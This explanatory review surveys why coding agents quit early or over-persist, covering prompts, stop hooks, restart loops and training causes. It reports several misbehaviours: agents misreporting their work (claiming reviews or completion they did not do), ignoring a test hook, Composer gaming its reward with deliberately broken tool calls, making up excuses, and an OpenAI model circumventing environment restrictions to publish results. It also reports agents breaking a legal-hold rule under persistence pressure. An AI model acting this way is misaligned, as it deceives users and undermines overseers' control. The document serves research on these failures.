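OpenAI reports that three reminders, to persist, to use tools instead of guessing, and to plan before each tool call, together raised GPT-4.1's internal score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, by "close to 20%". It credits planning with a 4% gain in a separate comparison but gives no figure for persistence alone. It also doesn't say whether the 20% is relative or in percentage points. If the gain led to the 55% that GPT-4.1 solved, the starting score was about 46% if the gain is relative, or about 35% if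 it is in percentage points.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* has a stronger version: "Never stop or hand back to the user when you encounter uncertainty". OpenAI also advises raising the reasoning effort and setting different thresholds for different tools, so that an agent asks before a payment or a file deletion but not before a search.

The same guide describes how Cursor, a code editor, discouraged GPT-5 from asking for permission. Its prompt explained that every edit would appear as a proposal the user could reject, so the model should make the change instead of asking whether to proceed. Similarly, Anthropic advises telling Sonnet 4.5 about compaction. Both approaches correct the model's understanding of its situation, which seems more likely to have a lasting effect than another instruction to keep going. Cursor reported better performance on long tasks but published no numbers.

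Progress messages are harder to get right. For GPT-5, OpenAI recommended asking for a plan at the start and a short update with each step. In September 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5-Codex Prompting Guide* told developers to remove such requests because they would lead to the model "stopping early before completing the task". GPT-5-Codex did not support progress messages. It probably stopped because it wrote the requested update without attaching a tool call, as in the translation example.

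OpenAI later addressed this in software. According to the *Codex Prompting Guide*, each message from GPT-5.3-Codex carries a label marking it as commentary or as the final answer. The harness has to store the label and send it back with the rest of the record, or performance can drop sharply. OpenAI doesn't explain the drop, but without the labels the model may treat its earlier updates as final answers. With the labels in place, GPT-5.3-Codex gives an update at least every six steps or ten tool calls.

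OpenAI's current advice, for GPT-6.2, is more conditional. OpenAI warns that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. If the model is about to end on a plan, an offer or a routine question, the suggested prompt tells it to take the next step instead, if authorized. It should stop only for a real block, a significant change of scope, a decision that belongs to the user, or an irreversible action. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* had already advised against using "ALWAYS" and "NEVER" for judgment calls such as when to keep working. The older persistence prompts relied heavily on both words.

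Too much persistence can make an agent do unnecessary work. Cursor found that a prompt demanding thoroughness, which had worked with earlier models, made GPT-5 search repeatedly on small tasks when it already had enough information.

### Task lists and stop hooks

A persistence prompt leaves the model to judge whether it has finished. A task list with checkable items leaves less to judgment:

1. The user or the agent writes each item with a test of completion, such as a command and its expected result.
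2. The agent works on one item and runs its test.
3. Before ending, it marks every remaining item as done, blocked or cancelled, with a reason for the last two.
4. The harness refuses to close an item whose test fails.

In its Codex prompt, OpenAI tells the agent to take the third step and not to end with items still pending. Claude Code can enforce the fourth step by running a script whenever an agent marks a task complete. If the script reports failing tests, the task stays open and the agent receives the error. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports how much these measures reduce early stopping.

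A stop hook checks the whole turn instead of one item. Anthropic describes the process for Claude Code:

1. The agent finishes responding, and Claude Code runs the hook before handing back control.
2. The hook receives the agent's last message, a list of background jobs and scheduled wake-ups, and a flag showing whether a hook has already sent the agent back.
3. The hook checks a condition, for example whether the agent has changed any code since it last ran the tests.
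4. If the condition fails, the hook blocks the stop and gives a reason, which the agent receives as its explanation for continuing.
5. After eight continuations in a row, Claude Code overrides the hook and ends the turn. The count returns to zero whenever the agent calls a tool.

If a stop hook checks the state of the project, an agent can't get past it just by rewording its message, as it could with the phrase-matching hook in the AMD complaint. The hook also needs the list of background jobs to distinguish an agent that has quit from one that is waiting for a build. The evidence that stop hooks improve finished work is still anecdotal, since the AMD log records how often a hook fired but not what the agent did next.

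### Restarting the agent until a test passes

An outer loop can restart an agent after it ends its run. The "Ralph" loop, which *BenchmarkAnything* (2026) credits to the developer Geoffrey Huntley, repeatedly gives the agent the same written specification until the agent succeeds. *BenchmarkAnything* uses one to turn collected software into test programs for chip simulators. The loop accepts a program only if it builds as a single self-contained file, runs without crashing and completes the part that the simulator will measure. It sets aside programs that can't meet these conditions, so it doesn't retry them forever.

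Goal modes build a similar loop into the product. With Claude Code's goal command, the user types a completion condition, and after each turn a second, smaller model reads the condition and the conversation. It returns one of three verdicts:

- If the condition is not yet met, the agent gets the evaluator's reason and starts another turn.
- If the condition is met, the goal ends as achieved.
- If the condition can never be met, the goal ends as failed.

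The evaluator skips turns that end while background work is still running. Osmani's *Practical Loop Engineering* quotes Anthropic's argument that an agent with defined criteria no longer has to decide what is "good enough" and end early. Anthropic recommends that a goal include one measurable end state, a way to prove the agent has reached it, and any limits the agent must respect. OpenAI's Codex also has goals, and OpenAI's *Prompting* gives the example of getting a home page to load in under one second.

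*LoopsBench* (2026) tested an outer loop that restarts the agent on long coding projects made of dependent units. The loop reduced early stalls and increased partial progress, but the share of fully solved work leveled off because later units were built on unfinished earlier ones. Results on the second terminal benchmark are more encouraging for strong models, since many of GPT-6 Astra's successes there probably came after the harness rejected its first claim to be done. An outer loop seems to help most when the agent was able to finish but stopped early.

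### A hook that the agent ignored

A stop hook can keep a run from ending, but the agent still has to act on the hook's message. In an April 2026 *Tell HN* post, the developer LatencyKills described a hook that required a test run after any code change. The developer reported that the hook had worked until Claude Opus 4.7, which repeatedly skipped the tests, apologized when asked about it, and skipped them again a few turns later.

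Some commenters on the post suspected the script. One blamed its exit code, but according to Anthropic's documentation, a hook can also block by printing an instruction in JSON, a structured text format, as this one did. Another said the JSON was invalid, which is plausible because the posted message contains line breaks where the format forbids them. However, the model admitted in its apology that it had claimed the hook was "firing incorrectly", which suggests that the message did reach it. A third commenter proposed that the model treats hook messages like text from a web page, which developers train models not to obey. Nobody in the thread tested these explanations, and a member of the Claude Code team asked for a session report.

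Under the current cap, an agent can end its run by replying to a hook eight times without calling a tool. A hook that runs the tests itself at least ensures that the user sees the result.

### Runs that continue after the work is done

An agent can also fail by continuing to reason or call tools after it has produced its final answer. *Diagnosing with Insights* calls this a termination miss.

*Termination Lag* (2026) measured how long coding agents keep working after their first correct patch, using five models, three benchmarks and two harnesses. In the main settings, a median of 35% to 60% of the steps in a solved run came after that patch. Agents spent most of these steps checking and exploring, and later edits sometimes broke the fix. Some of the checking was justified, because the agent can't know that its patch is correct.

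*Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined whether an agent's own passing tests could signal when to end a run. After its tests first passed, the open model Qwen3.6-27B ran 18 more commands, which accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs in one harness and 66% in another. The study then ended runs once the tests had passed twice on the same patch. In 386 new runs, this saved 23% of the cost and lowered the success rate by 1.0 percentage point, though the results don't rule out a loss of more than two points. The loss was 2.8 points in SWE-agent, where agents changed the patch after a pass in 40% of the stopped runs, and 0.3 points in mini-SWE-agent, where they did so in 10%.

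Some runs continue because a subtask stays open. In *Tasks run forever, after finishing the whole purpose for them*, a post on Google's forum, one user, Luiz_Gabriel, estimated that about a third of the time, agents in Google's Antigravity coding tool left file searches running after finding the answer.

An outer loop can keep an agent working on a problem it cannot solve until the money runs out. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), a conceptual paper, calls this the "unattended runaway" and proposes named end states, a detector for lack of progress, and a spending limit. Claude Code protects against this only in part. Its cap on stop hooks resets with every tool call, so an agent that runs one pointless command each time could continue indefinitely. In goal mode, users can add a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns".

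A hard limit on turns needs to leave room for the final report. In Anthropic's example of the failing tests, the report counts as a fourth turn, so a limit of three would have ended the run with an error and no report, even though the tests were already passing.

### Meeting the condition without doing the work

An agent that can't stop until a condition holds may meet the condition without doing what the user wanted. Claude Code's goal evaluator runs no commands and opens no files, so it judges only what the agent has put in the conversation. If the agent claims that all tests pass but hasn't run them, the evaluator might accept the claim. This is a design weakness, not a documented incident.

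The agent can also change the test or shrink the task. Anthropic's sample constraint, "no other test file is modified", guards against changes to the tests. *Knowing When to Stop* doesn't count tests the agent wrote itself when checking whether a claim of completion is supported. *BenchmarkAnything* lets its agents replace optional features with empty placeholders, which is fine for a chip benchmark. The same fix applied to the main feature would produce a program that runs without crashing but does nothing useful.

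Even an honest evaluator makes mistakes, and a loop ends at its first "yes". Suppose that the evaluator wrongly accepts unfinished work 2% of the time and that its errors are independent. The chance of a false ending within n checks is then

1 − 0.98ⁿ

which is about 45% after 30 checks. Real errors probably repeat from turn to turn, so the figure could be lower, but a longer task still gives the evaluator more chances to be wrong. A script that runs a fixed test doesn't have this problem, provided the agent can't edit the script. Claude Code also has an experimental kind of hook that starts a separate agent to read the files before it decides.

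## Training: what has been proposed and what has been tested

Stop hooks and restart loops send an agent back to work, but they don't reveal why it tried to stop. Most proposed explanations attribute this to training. Developers first train a base model to continue text from a very large collection of documents, then post-train it to follow instructions and use tools, partly through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the behavior in high-scoring attempts more common. If the scores favor ending early, the model can learn to do so without anyone intending it.

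Companies publish little about their post-training, so much of this remains conjecture.

| Proposed cause | Habit the model would learn | What should follow if it is true | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat training rewards handing the turn back | Reply, then wait for the user | Needless questions and progress reports, even on easy tasks | None, conjecture |
| Training limits or penalizes length | Wrap up before the limit | More early stops as a run gets longer | Experiment on one small model |
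| Practice environments contain faults | Treat failures as the environment's fault | False bug reports from fresh copies with no memory | None, conjecture |
| Scoring never punishes inaction | Ask or back out when failure is likely | More questions on harder tasks | One developer's account |
| Practice tasks are short | Only the early stages of a job | Poor recovery once something goes wrong | Experiment on one small model |

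### Handing back the turn

Chat training gives a model many examples of messaging the user after a short piece of work, so the model may do the same halfway through an overnight job. OpenAI's persistence prompts are consistent with this explanation, because they tell the model that the usual turn-taking doesn't apply, but they could reduce early stopping whatever its cause. A better test would be to post-train two copies of one base model, one with chat examples and one without, and count how often each stops partway through a long task to ask a question.

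### Limits on length

Reinforcement learning can penalize length directly. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes ThinkPrune, which gives no reward to any response above a token limit and tightens that limit during training. Another method, LCPO, rewards correct answers and penalizes length. Both methods control how much a model writes in one response, so they aren't evidence that companies penalize long agent runs.

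A limit would teach a model to submit unfinished work only if the grader sometimes accepted it. Suppose that an agent that tries to finish everything succeeds within the limit 60% of the time, and that the grader accepts a confident report on partial work 70% of the time. If each success scores 1 and each failure scores 0, stopping early earns 0.7 on average and trying to finish earns 0.6, so training favors stopping early.

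*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, mostly discusses Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The models tended to skip the harder parts of large tasks, which were also difficult to check automatically, and then gave excuses such as nonexistent time constraints. Stating a budget gave them another excuse to stop. The author suspects that training penalized length or cut off attempts that outgrew the context window. He also guesses that graders rewarded the models for skipping parts where they might visibly fail.

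The post also complicates Anthropic's report that context anxiety largely disappeared in Opus 4.5. It describes Opus 4.5 often finishing just before it ran out of context, and Opus 4.6 tending to cut work short at around 500,000 to 700,000 tokens of its million-token context. Both accounts could be accurate, since Anthropic was building applications in its own harness and the post describes large, loosely specified projects. When asked whether it had completed all its instructions, a model usually said at once that it had not. The information was therefore available to the model, but it may not have considered the question before stopping.

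An experiment supports part of this explanation. *Side effects of length penalty in RL* describes training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on math problems with a penalty for length. Laziness and shortcut strategies became more common, though the paper's overall conclusion was that the penalty had no critically bad side effects. Math problems involve much less work than an overnight coding job, so the effect on such a job may be larger or smaller.

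### When doing nothing is the safe choice

The best-documented case of a reward that encouraged handing work back comes from Cursor, the code editor company. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on how users react to its work, and can release a new version every five hours. Part of the reward depended on the model's edits, and Composer learned to put off risky ones by asking clarifying questions, because it was never penalized for code it hadn't written.

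An invented scoring rule shows how this happens. If an edit earns 1 point when the user keeps it and loses 1 point when the user rejects it, and the user keeps it with probability p, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

The expected score for an edit is negative whenever p, its probability of success, is below one half. A question scores 0, so asking has a higher expected score than editing on every task where the model will probably fail. Cursor's engineers noticed the shift toward asking through monitoring and adjusted the reward. Jackson and colleagues write that the rate of editing would otherwise have fallen steeply.

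Composer also learned to send deliberately broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor discarded examples with invalid calls and those tasks never counted against the model. Cursor now scores them as failures. This is the developer's account rather than a controlled experiment, and the interactions were mostly short, so it is better evidence about permission-seeking than about quitting long jobs. But Cursor could see the reward and the behavior together, which outside researchers cannot do with closed models.

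The discarded calls also suggest how practice in faulty environments might teach an agent to blame its surroundings. A broken test can't teach this on its own, because every attempt fails and gets the same score. Blaming the environment helps the model only if the grader accepts the excuse, or if the developer throws out runs that look broken and so spares the model a bad score. No experiment has tested this explanation. If it is true, a fresh copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro should call a button broken after its first missed click.

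Redwood Research reports that the Claude models often blamed failures on things outside their control and declared tasks impossible without good evidence. The author, who could not inspect the training, suspects that it penalized the models for failing tests and also for changing existing tests, since such changes can be a way of cheating. An agent penalized for both would have a reason to call a failing test irrelevant.

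Another conjecture, in *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, is that early stopping comes from evaluation awareness, a model's tendency to recognize that it may be taking a test. The paper cites an OpenAI result in which reinforcement learning on capability tasks alone increased how often a model mentioned being evaluated from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests, while the rate on capability tests stayed at zero. The capability-test result weakens the link to early stopping, since the work that coding agents leave unfinished looks much more like a capability test than an alignment test.

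### Practice on short tasks

Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, varied the length of an agent's training examples. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B, an open model, to imitate a stronger model's recorded work on command-line tasks. All versions used the same recordings, but each version's were cut off after a different length, from about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. Each version then attempted every task in the Terminal-Bench benchmark eight times.

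| Tokens kept per recording | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Successes after an error | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 78 | 24 | 61 | 10.2 |
| 8,000 | 97 | 25 | 72 | 21.7 |
| 12,000 | 111 | 29 | 82 | 35.4 |
| 16,000 | 110 | 26 | 83 | 50.8 |

The agent trained on the shortest recordings handled errors badly. On a task to extract data from a website, it noticed a bug but dismissed it as acceptable, corrected the wrong file, or spent the rest of its effort on an unrelated error. Dang and colleagues call this under-persistence. One possible reason is that cutting the recordings removes the endings of long jobs, so this agent was trained only on the endings of short ones.

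Longer recordings eventually made the agent persist too much. The version trained on 16,000 tokens often had a working script for the same website task, noticed a minor formatting issue, then broke the script or kept making the same correction. Its successful runs averaged 12.7 steps, compared with 10.8 for the 12,000-token version.

Training first on short recordings and then on longer ones raised the number of successes at 16,000 tokens from 110 to 126. The second stage used the three quarters of continuations that best matched what the model had already learned. Most of the gain came from the order of training rather than from this selection, which Dang and colleagues emphasize. Using all the continuations gave 123 successes, and using a random three quarters gave 122.

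The experiment shows that training length can change how persistently an agent works, but it doesn't separate persistence from skill, because an agent that recovers from more errors may simply be better at debugging. The model was also small and learned by imitation, whereas companies rely heavily on reinforcement learning for their largest agents.

Reinforcement learning may also weaken an agent's attention to its assignment. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered Qwen3-4B's attention to the text of the task in all three simulated environments tested. When the experimenters replaced the task, the trained model was also more likely to continue with actions that suited the old one. o3 did something similar when it searched for an old spreadsheet after the staff had assigned it computer games, although there is a simpler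 explanation in its notes. Training Qwen3-4B on altered task descriptions as well reduced the effect and raised success on unfamiliar tasks by 4.1 to 12.7 percentage points.

### Distress in Gemma and Gemini

Gemini 2.5 Pro's plea for help in the Village raised the question of whether some models give up because of how they respond to failure. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) tested nine models from seven families, including Google's open Gemma models and its Gemini models. They gave each model a task, often an unsolvable number puzzle, then rejected its answers over several turns with replies such as "No, that's not right. Try again." They collected 4,000 responses per model, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored each for frustration from 0 to 10, with 5 or more counted as high.

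In eight-turn conversations, over 70% of runs by Gemma's 27-billion-parameter model reached a high score, compared with under 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, so the repeated rejection had an effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash also criticized itself, and in one case it wrote that it would no longer attempt the task or answer messages calling it wrong.

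Soligo and Mikulik's team includes Anthropic staff, and Claude, an Anthropic model, scored the responses, so the scores could be biased against a competitor. GPT-5-mini rescored 260 responses, and its scores were within one point of Claude's in 78% of cases. The gap between the model families is much larger than the disagreement between the two scorers.

To find where the difference arises, Soligo and colleagues compared base models with the finished versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo, an open model family. Base models don't hold conversations well, so each model continued the same partly written replies. When the replies began neutrally, Gemma's finished version introduced high frustration in 6% of continuations and its base model in 2%. The finished Qwen and OLMo models did so in none. The base models of all three families behaved similarly, which points to post-training as the source of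 Gemma's problem. The researchers could not identify which part of post-training was responsible because they did not have access to Google's training data.

They then tried to remove the distress through training. Fine-tuning on 650 calm replies failed. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of replies to make one more likely and the other less likely, worked. After training on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated answers to number puzzles, the model's share of high-frustration responses fell from 35% to 0.3% across all the tests. Its scores on math, science and reasoning benchmarks did not fall, so it had not learned to abandon hard problems of that kind. However, when the researchers made it continue a reply that was already very distressed, 38% of its continuations still scored high for frustration.

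Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, tried a different remedy on Gemma, with up to 20 turns of rejection. They trained it to reply after many rejections as it would have without them, which brought distress close to zero. Three other methods, which matched the model's internal activations instead of its replies, increased distress. The researchers also gave the model a command to delete itself, which it used only when users rejected its answers. The activation methods left the rate of self-deletion as high as before or higher.

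These studies show that post-training can produce and remove a tendency to express distress after repeated failure. They don't show that this tendency causes stalling, because the models were answering questions without tools or a long assignment. Distress and stalling can also occur separately. Gemini 3 Pro catalogued bugs that didn't exist in the Village without expressing distress, and the OpenAI models mostly stalled calmly. Running the original and the calmer Gemma on the same long agent tasks would show whether calm makes an agent more persistent.

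### Training an agent to stop at the right time

*Done, But Still Working* describes an experiment in teaching a model when to end a run. One version learned to stop at points where its own tests passed, while a control version learned to stop equally late but at points unconnected to a passing test. Over 356 runs on 178 tasks, the first version's solve rate was 14.6 percentage points higher. A model can therefore learn to base stopping on evidence, which is more useful than learning to work longer or shorter in general.

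The method transferred less well to SWE-agent, a harness in which later edits more often fixed a patch that had already passed. The researchers tried to teach the model to stop there only after the fourth passing test, but the model narrowly missed the imitation standard they had set in advance.

Training may also reduce context anxiety. Igbinedion and colleagues report that models can learn other strategies for long problems without showing it. They suggest that models could perform better if they judged their own limits more accurately. This training needs to measure whether agents finish their work, or it may only change how they talk about stopping.

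### Differences between model families

In the Village, Gemini agents tended to report bugs, while OpenAI agents drifted to spreadsheets or waited. They had similar prompts, tools and goals, so the harness alone can't explain the difference. Some habits also recurred in successive models from the same company, such as o3 and GPT-5. Post-training is a plausible source of these habits, and the Gemma study adds some support because its base models behaved much more alike than its post-trained ones.

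The inference is still weak. A habit seen in a single running copy may come from that copy's own history, as Tekofsky notes, or from what other agents wrote in the chat. Comparing models in the same harness isn't necessarily fair either, since a model may work much better with the tool format its developer used in training. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, did far better in Codex than in SkillHorizon's own harness. A difference between model families seen in only one harness may partly reflect how well each model suits that harness.

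In Vending-Bench, models from several companies broke down after making the same mistake about a delivery date, which also limits how much differences in training can explain.

### What developers say about laziness

By mid-2026 "laziness" had become a common word for agents that do less than users ask. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) relays a case from computer scientist Stuart Russell in which Claude Code reported reviewing 80 files after opening only 11. In 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its Codex agent sometimes falsely claimed to have completed extremely difficult or impossible tasks.

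Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, told Nolan that human graders tend to prefer longer answers, so models learn to write more. He said developers then push for brevity to reduce costs, and if they push too hard, the models do less work. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer, also pointed to the cost of computing. He described laziness as a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Neither offered an experiment to support his explanation. Nolan also links the AMD complaint to a limit Anthropic introduced to make Claude more concise, but Anthropic introduced it two weeks after the complaint.

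Published attempts to fix the problem through training are narrow. Cursor changed its reward, and Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 to use its remaining context, which evidently did not prevent early stopping. A Redwood Research writer nevertheless expects improvement, because companies lose money when agents quit for no good reason. He gives about a 70% chance that the problems he describes will be greatly reduced within a year, and is more confident about needless early stops than about overselling. He is less optimistic about work that even experts find hard to check, where graders have the most trouble telling finished work from a convincing report.

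### Too much persistence

An agent that never gives up can do more damage than one that stops early. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. When earlier models ran into restrictions on their computing environment, they would "simply stop and return to the user," but the new model often kept looking for a way around them. In one test, its instructions were to post its results only to an internal channel, but the benchmark's documentation asked for a public submission. The model spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions and published the results.

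OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It found that its models remembered their instructions less well during long runs, and it trained the new one to retain them better. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a run and can pause it, then restored limited access. The company reports no serious circumvention in the first weeks after that, but it doesn't separate the training's effect from the monitor's.

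Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, measured how persistence affects rule-breaking, using prompts instead of training. They gave agents three office tasks that no one could complete without breaking a documented rule. In one, the agent had to shrink a record store below a size limit, which was possible only by deleting records under a legal hold. The safe choice was to stop and report the problem. In the persistence condition, the prompt told the agent not to leave the task unfinished, and when the agent tried to stop, the harness sent it back to work, up to six times.

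Rule-breaking rose from 29.2% to 58.3% of runs across four models. The one commercial model went from zero to 27.1%. For the three open models, Lee and colleagues also varied how a simulated user responded:

| Condition | Runs that broke a rule |
|---|---|
| No added persistence, no user | 38.9% |
| Added persistence, no user | 68.8% |
| Added persistence, user says to keep going and expresses trust | 65.3% |
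| Added persistence, user asks the agent to justify its last action | 41.7% |

The tasks were impossible by design, so these rates don't measure how often persistence causes harm in ordinary work. The comparison also started from a harness that already told agents to keep working until the task was complete. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) uses the same harness but removes those instructions from its comparison condition.

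Lee and colleagues also tested a remedy that doesn't need an attentive user. They asked agents to keep a file explaining what they were doing and the basis for each decision. In three models working alone, this lowered rule-breaking from 51.4% to 35.4%, compared with 25.0% when a user questioned the agent. The commercial model's rate fell to 2.1%, but the rate for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, stayed at 54.2% even though it kept the file in every run.
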